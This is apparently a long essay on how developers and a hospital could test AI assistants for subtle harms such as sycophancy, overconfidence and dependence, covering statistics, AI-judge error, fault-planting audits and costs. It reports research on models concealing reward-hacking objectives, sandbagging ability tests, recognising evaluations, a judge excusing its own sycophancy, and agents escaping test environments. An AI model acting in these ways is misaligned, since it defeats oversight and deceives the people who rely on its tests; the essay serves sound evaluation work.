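With labels of this kind, testers can also calculate the chance that two randomly chosen answers share the same main idea, which is an easier measure to interpret. They square each idea's share of the answers and add the results. If 50% of answers compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver, the chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%.

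Even a sound result of this sort describes only models. Writers reject suggestions, edit them and word their requests differently, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. To find out whether AI makes people's writing more alike, researchers would have to assign some writers to use it and others not to, then compare the similarity within each group. A hundred writers make 4,950 pairs of texts, but the analysis has to treat them as 100 writers, or it will greatly overstate the certainty of the result. If people who don't use AI start to imitate those who do, the difference between the groups will shrink. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole classes or workplaces instead of individuals.

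### Whether developers can test before release

A developer could object that these harms come from how people use a model, not from faults in the model itself. For example, whether a programmer learns depends on whether they ask the assistant to explain a concept or have it write everything. The developer also can't observe a year of use before release, and the model may be retired before the year is up, as happened with several versions of GPT-4o.

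The objection is right about long-term outcomes, but the developer's choices still matter. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and others in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, then 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. Students whose GPT-4 tutor was instructed to give hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and had no detectable deficit in the exam. The trial shows that a developer can compare two designs before choosing which to sell, though it doesn't prove that the hints removed the harm completely.

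A developer can test for harms that take longer to appear by measuring a proxy, something observable now that should predict the later outcome. A proxy for dependence could be how often the assistant discourages a simulated user from ending a conversation or seeing friends. For loss of skill, it could be how often the assistant gives learners a full solution before they have tried the problem. For narrowing, it could be the chance that two answers share the same main idea. A developer could run all three tests before every update.

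Researchers mostly do not know how well these proxies predict the harm, and some plausible ones fail. Performance with AI is a poor guide to skill, as Bastani's students showed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found that people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI overestimated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

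Withholding answers is a more promising proxy for protecting skill, but it could also mislead. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, 329 students got different AI feedback. Those who were told directly what to improve had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only questions to reflect on. Novices often couldn't act on the questions. Revising an assignment isn't the same as learning from it, but a developer who simply minimised direct answers might produce a worse tutor.

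The evidence is weakest for dependence. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different versions of a chatbot for four weeks and found no significant differences in their outcomes. A proxy that distinguished between those versions would therefore have predicted little, either because the differences between them don't matter or because four weeks was too short to see an effect.

To check a proxy, a developer could randomly assign users to versions of an assistant that score differently on it, then measure the outcome weeks later. Random assignment matters because lonely users may prompt more affectionate replies, so a correlation between affectionate replies and loneliness would not show that the replies cause loneliness. Fan proposes a programme of this kind for skill. It would link consenting users' usage records to independent tests of what they can do unaided, while varying whether the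 AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt. Such trials cost far more than running a set of prompts, but a developer could reuse a proxy that passed one.

A proxy can also stop working once developers train a model to score well on it. An assistant that learned to add "have you spoken to a friend?" to every reply would score very well in the hospital's simulation, but the widowed patient might soon stop reading the line. So the hospital would still need to follow real patients. If it can't offer the assistant to everyone at once, it could choose at random who starts now and who starts in three months, and ask both groups during those months how often they see other people.

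## Checking that a test could detect the harm

Suppose the hospital writes 300 prompts that invite its AI assistant to flatter patients, and the assistant passes every one. Either the assistant rarely flatters patients, or the test couldn't detect the flattery. The tester can find out which by checking whether there were enough prompts, how often the judge makes mistakes, whether the test detects faults planted on purpose, and whether the prompts resemble what patients write.

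### How many cases a clean result needs

An assistant that fails with probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a drug trial finds no case of a suspected side effect, researchers use the rule of three, which divides three by the number of patients to get an approximate 95% upper limit on the side effect's rate. By the same rule, if an AI assistant completes 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, so it could still fail in 10,000 of a million conversations. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

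The rule works only if the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial with no recorded side effects doesn't prove that a treatment has none, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the hospital's judge misses half of all flattering replies, 300 clean results can't support an upper limit below 2%.

The tests also have to be independent. The 300 prompts might be 30 patients' stories, each worded in ten ways. If the wording hardly affects the reply, the tester has closer to 30 tests than 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. The same arithmetic applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 30 of the hospital's prompts are in Polish, the failure rate for patients who write in Polish could be as high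 as about 10% despite a clean result.

Some failures are too rare to find by running more prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a given failure, even when that likelihood is tiny. They found that the highest likelihood in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, which let them forecast failures at up to about 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. Their examples include help with dangerous chemistry, so the method may work less well for everyday harms such as flattery.

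A calibration test never comes out clean, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets a tenth of its 90% answers wrong. The tester has to tell one error rate from another, and the number of checked answers this takes is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the accuracy the model's confidence implies, and p₁ is the lower accuracy the tester wants to be able to detect. The value 1.645 limits the chance of failing a well-calibrated model to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a model whose accuracy is only p₁. The last column below is based on a patient who finds out each year whether 20 of the answers the assistant gave with 90% confidence were right.

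| True accuracy of answers given at 90% | Checked answers needed | Time for one patient to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33 | Under 2 years |
| 80% | 69 | 3½ years |
| 85% | About 250 | 13 years |
| 87% | About 670 | 34 years |
| 89% | About 5,700 | Nearly 290 years |

The patient would also have to keep a written tally all that time, and the developer would have to leave the model unchanged. A single user might therefore notice severe overconfidence, but not a gap of three points. A hospital with 1,000 such patients could collect 670 checked answers in under two weeks.

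### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An AI judge's errors distort the measured rate of flattery. A judge's sensitivity is the share of flattering replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. Suppose the hospital's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 120 of 1,000 replies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | 75 | 18 | 93 |
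| **Acceptable** | 45 | 862 | 907 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The tester sees only the bottom row, but can work back to the true rate if the judge's accuracy is known:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.3%. More than a third of the flags are false alarms. With this judge, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

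The correction also changes comparisons. If an update cuts the flagged rate from 12% to 8%, flattery appears to have fallen by a third. The corrected rates are 9.3% and 4%, a fall of more than half.

Epidemiologists devised the formula for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI judges. To estimate the judge's accuracy, people label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored. The precision of the estimated rate depends heavily on the size of that sample. If the hospital's figures for the judge came from 100 flattering and 100 acceptable replies, the paper's method gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 2% to 15%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because acceptable replies are so common, so the hospital would do better to label more acceptable replies than flattering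 ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction fails when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because the formula divides by their sum minus one (Youden's J). For a judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, J is 0.2, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

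Reusing a judge's accuracy figures from one model on another is also risky. Suppose the updated assistant has a warmer tone, and the judge's specificity on its acceptable replies drops to 90%. If the judge flags 12% of replies from both versions, correcting with the old figures gives 9.3% for both, but the new version's true rate is 2.9%. Fiedler found this problem with biology questions, where the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing one model's figures for both led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction.

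### How well AI judges agree with people

Some recent checks of judges against human raters are encouraging. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% agreement between pairs of human raters. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people checked a sample of the judge's labels. The judge agreed with a person on 79.0% of the yes-or-no questions, while two people agreed on only 72.9%. The paper suggests that the judge was more accurate than the people, which would explain the figures, but people who disagree this often are a weak standard for measuring accuracy.

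A judge that scores well on a test set can still produce mostly false alarms in use if failures are much rarer there. The sycophancy judge in *PersistBench* (2026) was tested on 50 responses that people had labelled, about 31 of which were failures. It caught 81% of the failures, and 83% of its flags were right. It therefore appears to have wrongly flagged five of the other 19 responses, or 26%. If only 9% of replies were sycophantic, as in the hospital's example, the same error rates would make about three-quarters of its flags wrong.

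False-alarm rates vary widely between the models used as judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had 20 model configurations judge conversations with AI companions, and the share of harmless ones they wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% and GPT-5.4 flagged 26%. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests responses against human rights standards, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while another did the opposite. Testers therefore can't assume that judges err in a particular direction.

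In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutored simulated students who held a misconception and pressed the tutor to agree. Both models then judged all the replies. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own, although 322 of them were sycophantic according to the final labels. It was also too lenient with Claude, flagging 5.3% of its replies when the final labels marked 14.0% as sycophantic, so favouring its own work can't be the whole explanation. A developer that used only GPT-5.2 as a judge would have reported that GPT-5.2 never gave in to students.

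Using two judges helped, because Kasneci and Kasneci could review every reply on which the judges disagreed. But when they checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, they relabelled ten as sycophantic. If that share holds for all the replies that both judges passed, the true rate of sycophancy was about 23%, not the 14% they report. The sample is small, though, and they did the relabelling themselves.

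Agreement with people also depends on what the judge has to decide. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". A missing referral is easier to spot than embellishment, which is a matter of degree. A majority vote of three judges (0.74) agreed with people no better than the best single judge (0.75).

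*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared a sycophancy judge with human raters on 73 responses. The judge agreed well with the raters on whether the model had challenged the user (kappa 0.78), but its scores for how sycophantic each response was had a correlation of only 0.23 with theirs. The hospital should therefore check its judge separately on every criterion it reports, and check yes-or-no verdicts separately from severity scores.

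### Planting faults on purpose

Testers can also measure a judge's accuracy by inserting known errors and checking whether the judge flags them. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a test version of a hospital's patient database. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these records with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing blood test. Six openly available models judged the originals and the copies separately. Each judge's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

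Judges shown only the agent's final answer scored about zero and flagged more than half of the correct records. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data the database had returned, they flagged only 7% of correct records, and their score rose to 0.81 for errors that left the final answer unchanged. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance and made them worse at noticing misreported values. This suggests that the hospital should give its judge the pharmacists' agreed answers and the patient's details, but be cautious about including the assistant's reasoning.

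The original benchmark's automatic grader passed all 38 records in which Ghafouri had removed a required blood test, because it didn't check for that step. A medical version of one judge model did worse than the general version and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses, so a specialist model isn't automatically the safer choice.

The hospital can plant faults in the assistant too. It could make a copy with a standing instruction to agree with patients, like Naveed and Fain's hard-sycophantic persona, and run the 300 prompts on it. If the copy also passes, the test can't detect flattery.

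Such gross flattery is easy to catch, so the tester should also plant weaker faults. One way is to replace one in ten of the ordinary assistant's replies with replies from the flattering copy. If the ordinary assistant flatters in 10% of replies and the copy in 90%, the mixture will flatter in 18%. With the judge described above and a separate set of 300 prompts for each version, the tester would detect that rise only about half the time, so they would need a larger test.

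A harder exercise is to search for a fault without knowing what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and others trained a model to earn high reward scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. It also describes a later exercise by Taylor and others, in which auditors with access only to a model's responses could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on ability tests.

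Exercises with people are hard to repeat because people can't search afresh for a fault they already know about. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They made 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to reveal its behaviour. The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted each version and then produced ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

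The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary chat. It reliably identified constant flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond, which showed in ordinary responses. But when the model deferred to users even when they were wrong, the investigator succeeded in only 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 of 64 when it was also given summaries of longer conversations from an automated testing tool. The same summaries made it worse at finding some other behaviours, because it relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

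One hidden behaviour was that the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat seldom revealed this. The investigator identified it in 29 of 32 runs when using a tool that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The tool helped because many of the invented users mentioned working at Anthropic.

Finding a planted fault shows only that a test can detect that fault, at that strength, when planted by that method. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours using different training methods. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% for the method that made the behaviours easiest to find and 22.2% for the one that made them hardest. Faults that arise by accident in normal training may be harder still to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually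 clear traces. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which a real tester doesn't.

Failing to find a planted fault is more conclusive than finding one. If the hospital's test misses flattery that the hospital planted, a clean result on the real assistant is no evidence that it doesn't flatter. The tester also knows which replies the test should have caught and can look for the reason it missed them.

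### Whether the test resembles use

A test that catches every planted fault can still give the wrong rate of harm if it uses deliberately difficult prompts instead of the kind users write.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the misbehaviour in these replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

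The researchers looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where they could compare the two methods, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, drawn from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. A developer who relied on the challenging prompts could easily have thought a behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

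The method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed. Its largest error was on a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which it predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. Most large errors arose because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions in which the product runs, such as the tools available to the model. The method also covers only one new reply per conversation, so it would miss harms that build up over many exchanges.

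Replaying conversations is easiest for a developer with a huge number of them. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of cases, and by the rule of three it takes about 100,000 replies without the misbehaviour to rule out a rate that high. But the method still gave useful, though weaker, predictions with the public WildChat conversations, so outside testers can try it too. With patients' permission, the hospital could replay messages they have already sent.

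Realistic prompts also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These figures measure how well models can recognise tests when asked. They don't show how often models think about being tested, or whether thinking about it changes their behaviour.

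Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and others that a model's remarks about being tested have limited effect on its behaviour. Li and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-related behaviour by altering the parts of a model that represent being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

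Testers can look for the problem by counting how often a model mentions being tested, both in the test and in ordinary use. The developer of a model called Beam did this for its safety tests and found about the same rate as in real traffic, except in tests of attempts to get round the model's safeguards (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A higher rate in the test suggests that the prompts are contrived. A similar rate is weaker evidence that they are realistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the report acknowledges.

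*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those in the task and those in the surroundings, such as an artificial-looking computer system. Clues in the task may be unavoidable when testers study high-stakes situations where nobody yet uses AI. Testers of a hospital's assistant have an easier job because most of its harms arise from ordinary questions. They can copy the spelling, length and tone of patients' messages, include the irrelevant details that patients mention, and scatter the test questions among routine ones about appointments and parking.

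## What the tests cost and which to run first

Writing realistic prompts, planting faults and checking the judge all take time and money, and no hospital can run every test it could design. The time and money go on six things: using the model, preparing questions with known answers, paying experts or participants, analysing the results, getting access to the system and its records, and waiting. The amount needed for each varies greatly between tests, so time and money explain some gaps in testing much better than others.

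### Using the model

Model use is cheap when a test scores single replies. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model that Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's cheaper Opus arrives weeks before its IPO* (2026). Suppose the hospital sends 2,000 questions of 300 tokens each and gets answers of 500 tokens:

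(2,000 × 300 × $4 + 2,000 × 500 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.40 + $20 = $22.40

That would pay for both versions of the hospital's 1,000 matched messages. It is a minimum, because Opus 5.5 also produces hidden reasoning tokens. Customers can't switch these off, and developers usually charge for them as output. With 2,000 of them per question, the bill would be about $102. Customers who can wait for batch results pay half. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the same test would cost at least $56.

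Even very large samples are affordable by this measure. It would take 30,000 clean results to put the upper limit on a failure rate at one in 10,000. They would cost about $340, excluding hidden reasoning, and using an AI judge might double that.

Agents are much more expensive to test because they read files, run commands and correct their own work over many steps. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or nearly $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of programming tasks can cost over $2,200, and developers may need dozens of passes while they work on a product.

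The software around the model also affects the cost of testing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. A hospital avoids most of this expense if its assistant only answers questions and doesn't book appointments or update records.

### Known answers and expert time

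Producing test questions with known answers usually costs far more than generating the model's replies to them. The price of this human work varies widely across four studies. *MRMR* (2025) paid annotators to label questions in their own academic subjects for a test of document search. Physicians settled the labels for a medical benchmark in *ProMedical* (2026), medical experts checked health claims for *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), and physicians wrote and reviewed Japanese test cases for *JHealthBench-L* (2026).

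| Study | Time and pay | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| *MRMR* | 14 minutes to label and check a question, at $7 an hour | About $1.60 |
| *ProMedical* | Fixed fee for a physician | $4 |
| *Decide less, communicate more* | 20 minutes per claim, at $22 to $35 an hour | $7 to $12 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | One hour per case, shared between a writer and two reviewers | 11,000 yen, or about $70 at 150 yen to the dollar |

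The range reflects local wages as well as the difficulty of the work. Agreed answers to 1,000 patients' questions would cost the hospital about $7,300 to $11,700 at the rates in *Decide less, communicate more*, and over $70,000 at the rate in *JHealthBench-L*. *JHealthBench-L* paid its physicians 860,000 yen in total, nearly 100 times the $60 it spent on commercial models, though it also ran models on local hardware.

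Finding experts and labelling data also take time. Choosing five people from 117 applicants for *Decide less, communicate more* took four weeks, and the labelling for *MRMR* took three months.

Testers can reduce the bill by giving simpler work to cheaper staff. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice, 16 undergraduates wrote 800 requests for advice and were paid $560 in total. Two legal experts then spent 15 hours each checking whether each request gave enough information, which cost $450 at $15 an hour. The hospital could ask pharmacy students to draft patients' questions, although pharmacists would still have to agree on the answers. It can also reuse the questions for every update, provided they stay private and medical advice hasn't changed. If a $10,000 set is used for ten updates, it costs $1,000 per test.

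Most of the cost of analysis is staff time. If a pharmacist needs four minutes to label a reply, labelling 200 replies to check the AI judge takes about 13 hours. Somebody also has to do the statistics, read the failures and decide what to change. A test of single replies might need a few days of this work, while a trial with repeated surveys could need months.

### Participants, access and delay

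The four-week ChatGPT trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) gives an idea of what long studies cost. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed the study. Those payments come to $98,100, before staff time or the cost of running the chatbot.

Studies of this kind also take a lot of administrative work. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, researchers sent reminders, checked screenshots to confirm participants had done their daily task, interviewed them, and surveyed them again four weeks after the final interview.

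Cost doesn't explain every weakness of these trials, though. Fang and colleagues divided people among nine combinations of chatbot version and task, with about 109 people finishing in each. A tenth group of that size, with no chatbot, would have added only about $11,000 in payments and let the researchers estimate the effect of using ChatGPT compared with not using it.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money for a developer. OpenAI replaced the model behind free ChatGPT in October 2026, when that model was three weeks old, so a four-week trial of it would have ended after the replacement. Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing a design choice that will outlast the model, such as whether a tutor gives hints or solutions.

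Outsiders usually can't buy access to an unreleased model or to a developer's records of conversations at any price.

### What cost can explain

Cost is a strong reason long-term trials are scarce. They need hundreds of people, months of work and a product that stays the same long enough to study. $100,000 in payments can be too much for a university department.

Cost is a weak explanation for missing calibration tests once questions with known answers exist. A developer that reports accuracy has already paid for the questions, the replies and the marking. Asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage might add 20 tokens to each answer, or 80 cents for 2,000 answers on Opus 5.5, not counting hidden reasoning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, and something other than cost must explain that.

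A hospital that starts with no test questions would spend perhaps $10,000. Tests of flattery and unequal treatment often cost less because a tester can compare two replies without knowing the perfect answer. Their main costs are writing good prompts and checking the judge.

### Tools that write and score the tests

Software can now do much of the test writing. Anthropic has released two free tools, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025, that use language models to simulate the user and score the resulting conversations.

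Petri is a tool for exploring how a model behaves. The tester describes a situation in a short instruction, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test. A judge model then scores each conversation on several measures and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models, covering deception, sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). That may make other developers more willing to accept Petri's results.

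Bloom measures how often a model shows one named behaviour, so it is closer to a targeted evaluation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the tester's description of the behaviour, with any examples, and works out how the behaviour would appear in practice.
2. It invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, including who the user is and what instructions the assistant has.
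3. It plays the user, and any software the assistant can operate, while the model under test responds.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and another model summarises the whole set.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including support for users' delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. A score of 7 or more usually counts as the behaviour being present. The tests took only a few days to design and generate.

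The researchers tested Bloom by using standing instructions to give models ten unusual behaviours, including flattery, deference to users and emotional bonding. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the conversations and found that the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong faults, but not that it detects mild ones.

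Scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with people's scores on 40 conversations. But there were only three or four conversations for each of the 12 behaviours, so the hospital couldn't assume the judge was equally good at recognising flattery of patients. The researchers had also improved the judge's instructions by studying mistakes, particularly those of Claude models.

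Results can depend on which model plays the user. One planted behaviour, a tone that grew steadily more excited, raised the average score by about six points when other models played the user but by only about one when GPT-5 did. In a test of whether models favour themselves, changing how much the evaluating model reasoned altered the ranking of the four models tested, although the least biased one stayed the same. Two testers using Bloom to measure the same behaviour could therefore report different rates, so they need to publish their settings with their results, as Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues recommend.

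Bloom is poorly suited to several of the tests a hospital needs. Its judge may grade factual answers incorrectly, so the tool can't replace the pharmacists in a calibration test. Its conversations vary, so two prompts meant to differ by exactly one word may differ by more, though testers can fix the wording of single messages. Like other simulations, it can't show whether a person would become dependent.

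Both tools also share the weaknesses of AI judges and artificial prompts. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that Petri's judges often run on the same underlying models as those they test and may inherit their biases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, because models were noticing the tests. Digital Trends relays Anthropic's warning that Opus 5.5 still often seems to recognise when someone is evaluating it, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

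These tools should make the shortage of tests temporary for behaviours that appear within a conversation, such as flattery, because a tester who can describe the behaviour clearly can get hundreds of conversations without writing them. The shortage will last longer where a test needs expert answers, people to check the judge, or participants who use a system for months. Somebody also still has to think of the harm to test for. Petri can find behaviour that nobody expected, but only in the kinds of situation that testers ask it to explore.

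### A way to rank the tests

A tester with a limited budget can estimate how much hidden harm each test would reveal for the money:

priority = likely harm × people affected × (1 − chance that ordinary use reveals it) × chance that the test finds it ÷ cost

Likely harm is the average damage per affected person multiplied by the chance that the fault exists. People affected is the number of people the fault would harm in a year if it exists. The chance that ordinary use reveals the fault should include only discoveries made before most of the damage is done. The chance that the test finds the fault depends on the sample and the judge, and testers can plant faults to help estimate it.

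Suppose the hospital has 20,000 patients a year and measures harm in points, with one point for an unnecessary visit to a doctor. It considers three tests, using rough guesses for every input:

| Harm and test | Likely harm per person | People affected | Chance that use reveals it | Chance that the test finds it | Cost | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident answers about medicines: calibration test with new questions | 5 | 400 | 10% | 80% | $12,000 | 120 |
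| Yielding to patients' mistaken beliefs: pressure test with the same questions | 5 | 150 | 20% | 70% | $2,000 | 210 |
| Emotional dependence: four-week trial | 20 | 40 | 20% | 30% | $150,000 | 1.3 |

The overconfidence test could be expected to reveal 5 × 400 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,440 points of hidden harm. At a cost of $12,000, that is 120 points per $1,000.

The pressure test ranks first only because it uses questions already bought for the calibration test. If the hospital had to spend $10,000 on questions for the pressure test alone, the test's score would fall to 35. Buying the two tests together makes more sense, as they cost $14,000 and have a combined score of 133.

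The trial comes last by a wide margin. Even if dependence did 50 times as much harm as the hospital assumed, the calibration test would still rank higher. Simulated long conversations would be a cheaper way to look for dependence. At a cost of $3,000, with only a 15% chance of finding the problem, they would score 32. Other inputs could easily change the order of two tests with similar scores, so it is worth trying a high and a low value for each input.

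A trial that ranks low for a hospital can still be worth buying for a developer. The hospital's trial would reveal about 192 points of harm for $150,000. If a developer with 500 million users ran the same trial, and its users were affected at the same rate, it would reveal 4.8 million points for the same money. The three tests would rank in the same order, but all of them would be worth buying. Harms common to many customers are therefore best tested once, by the developer or by a group of buyers.

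The hospital should allow for two weaknesses in the formula. The formula assumes that somebody will act on the result, so a test that could not change any decision should score zero. It also favours harms that are already easy to measure, because it gives a score close to zero to a terrible harm that has no good test. Testers should set aside some money to develop new tests, or such harms will stay at the bottom of the list.

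### Severe harms and subtle ones

Ranking harms is much harder when one of them is a catastrophe. Many researchers think testing should concentrate on catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, and on loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that people don't want and people can no longer stop them. Others want a guaranteed share of testing to go to milder harms that affect huge numbers of people.

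The main argument for testing for severe harms first is that they can't be reversed. Complaints, journalism and later research can help correct a mild harm after release, as when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but a test for a catastrophe such as a pandemic is useful only if it is run beforehand. Such tests also need scarce experts and have to be repeated as models become more capable. The danger has some basis in real events, since Digital Trends mentions that AI agents had escaped from testing environments shortly before the release of Opus 5.5.

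Even a very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a common nuisance. If a disaster that killed 100 million people had a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. People who worry about human extinction would also count the loss of all future generations, which would make the expected harm far greater.

The case for a fixed share starts with the same arithmetic. If 500 million people each lost one hour a year to bad advice, the total would be about 57,000 years, as much as if more than 1,100 people each lost their remaining 50 years of life. On these invented figures, the two harms are about the same size. A tenfold error in either estimate would determine which harm looks larger, and estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can easily be wrong by more than that.

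When estimates are this uncertain, following a strict ranking may leave no budget for the milder harms, because there is always another severe scenario to test. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for them protects against the possibility that the ranking is wrong. It is also likely to reveal more, because the first tests of a neglected harm tend to be more informative than the hundredth test of a familiar one.

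Calibration and sycophancy tests also help with severe risks, because people who supervise powerful AI systems will rely on models to report problems and judge other models. A model that sounds certain when it is wrong, or agrees with whatever its supervisor believes, is dangerous in that role. A test on patients' questions would need different material for this purpose.

Defenders of severe-first testing can reply that a fixed share is arbitrary, and that staff time is limited as well as money. If the same few engineers build both kinds of test, each week they spend on tests for flattery is time they can't spend on tests for biological weapons. This objection is serious where staff are scarce, but it applies less to pharmacists, teachers and social psychologists, who could not easily switch to testing for weapons or loss of control.

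At current prices, reserving a small fixed share of the testing budget for subtle harms seems the better policy for a large developer. The three tests in the hospital's table cost $164,000 together, which would be under 2% of a $10 million budget. Taking that much from the work on catastrophes would hardly weaken it, while spending nothing on subtle harms would leave them unmeasured. This argument doesn't support dividing the budget equally.

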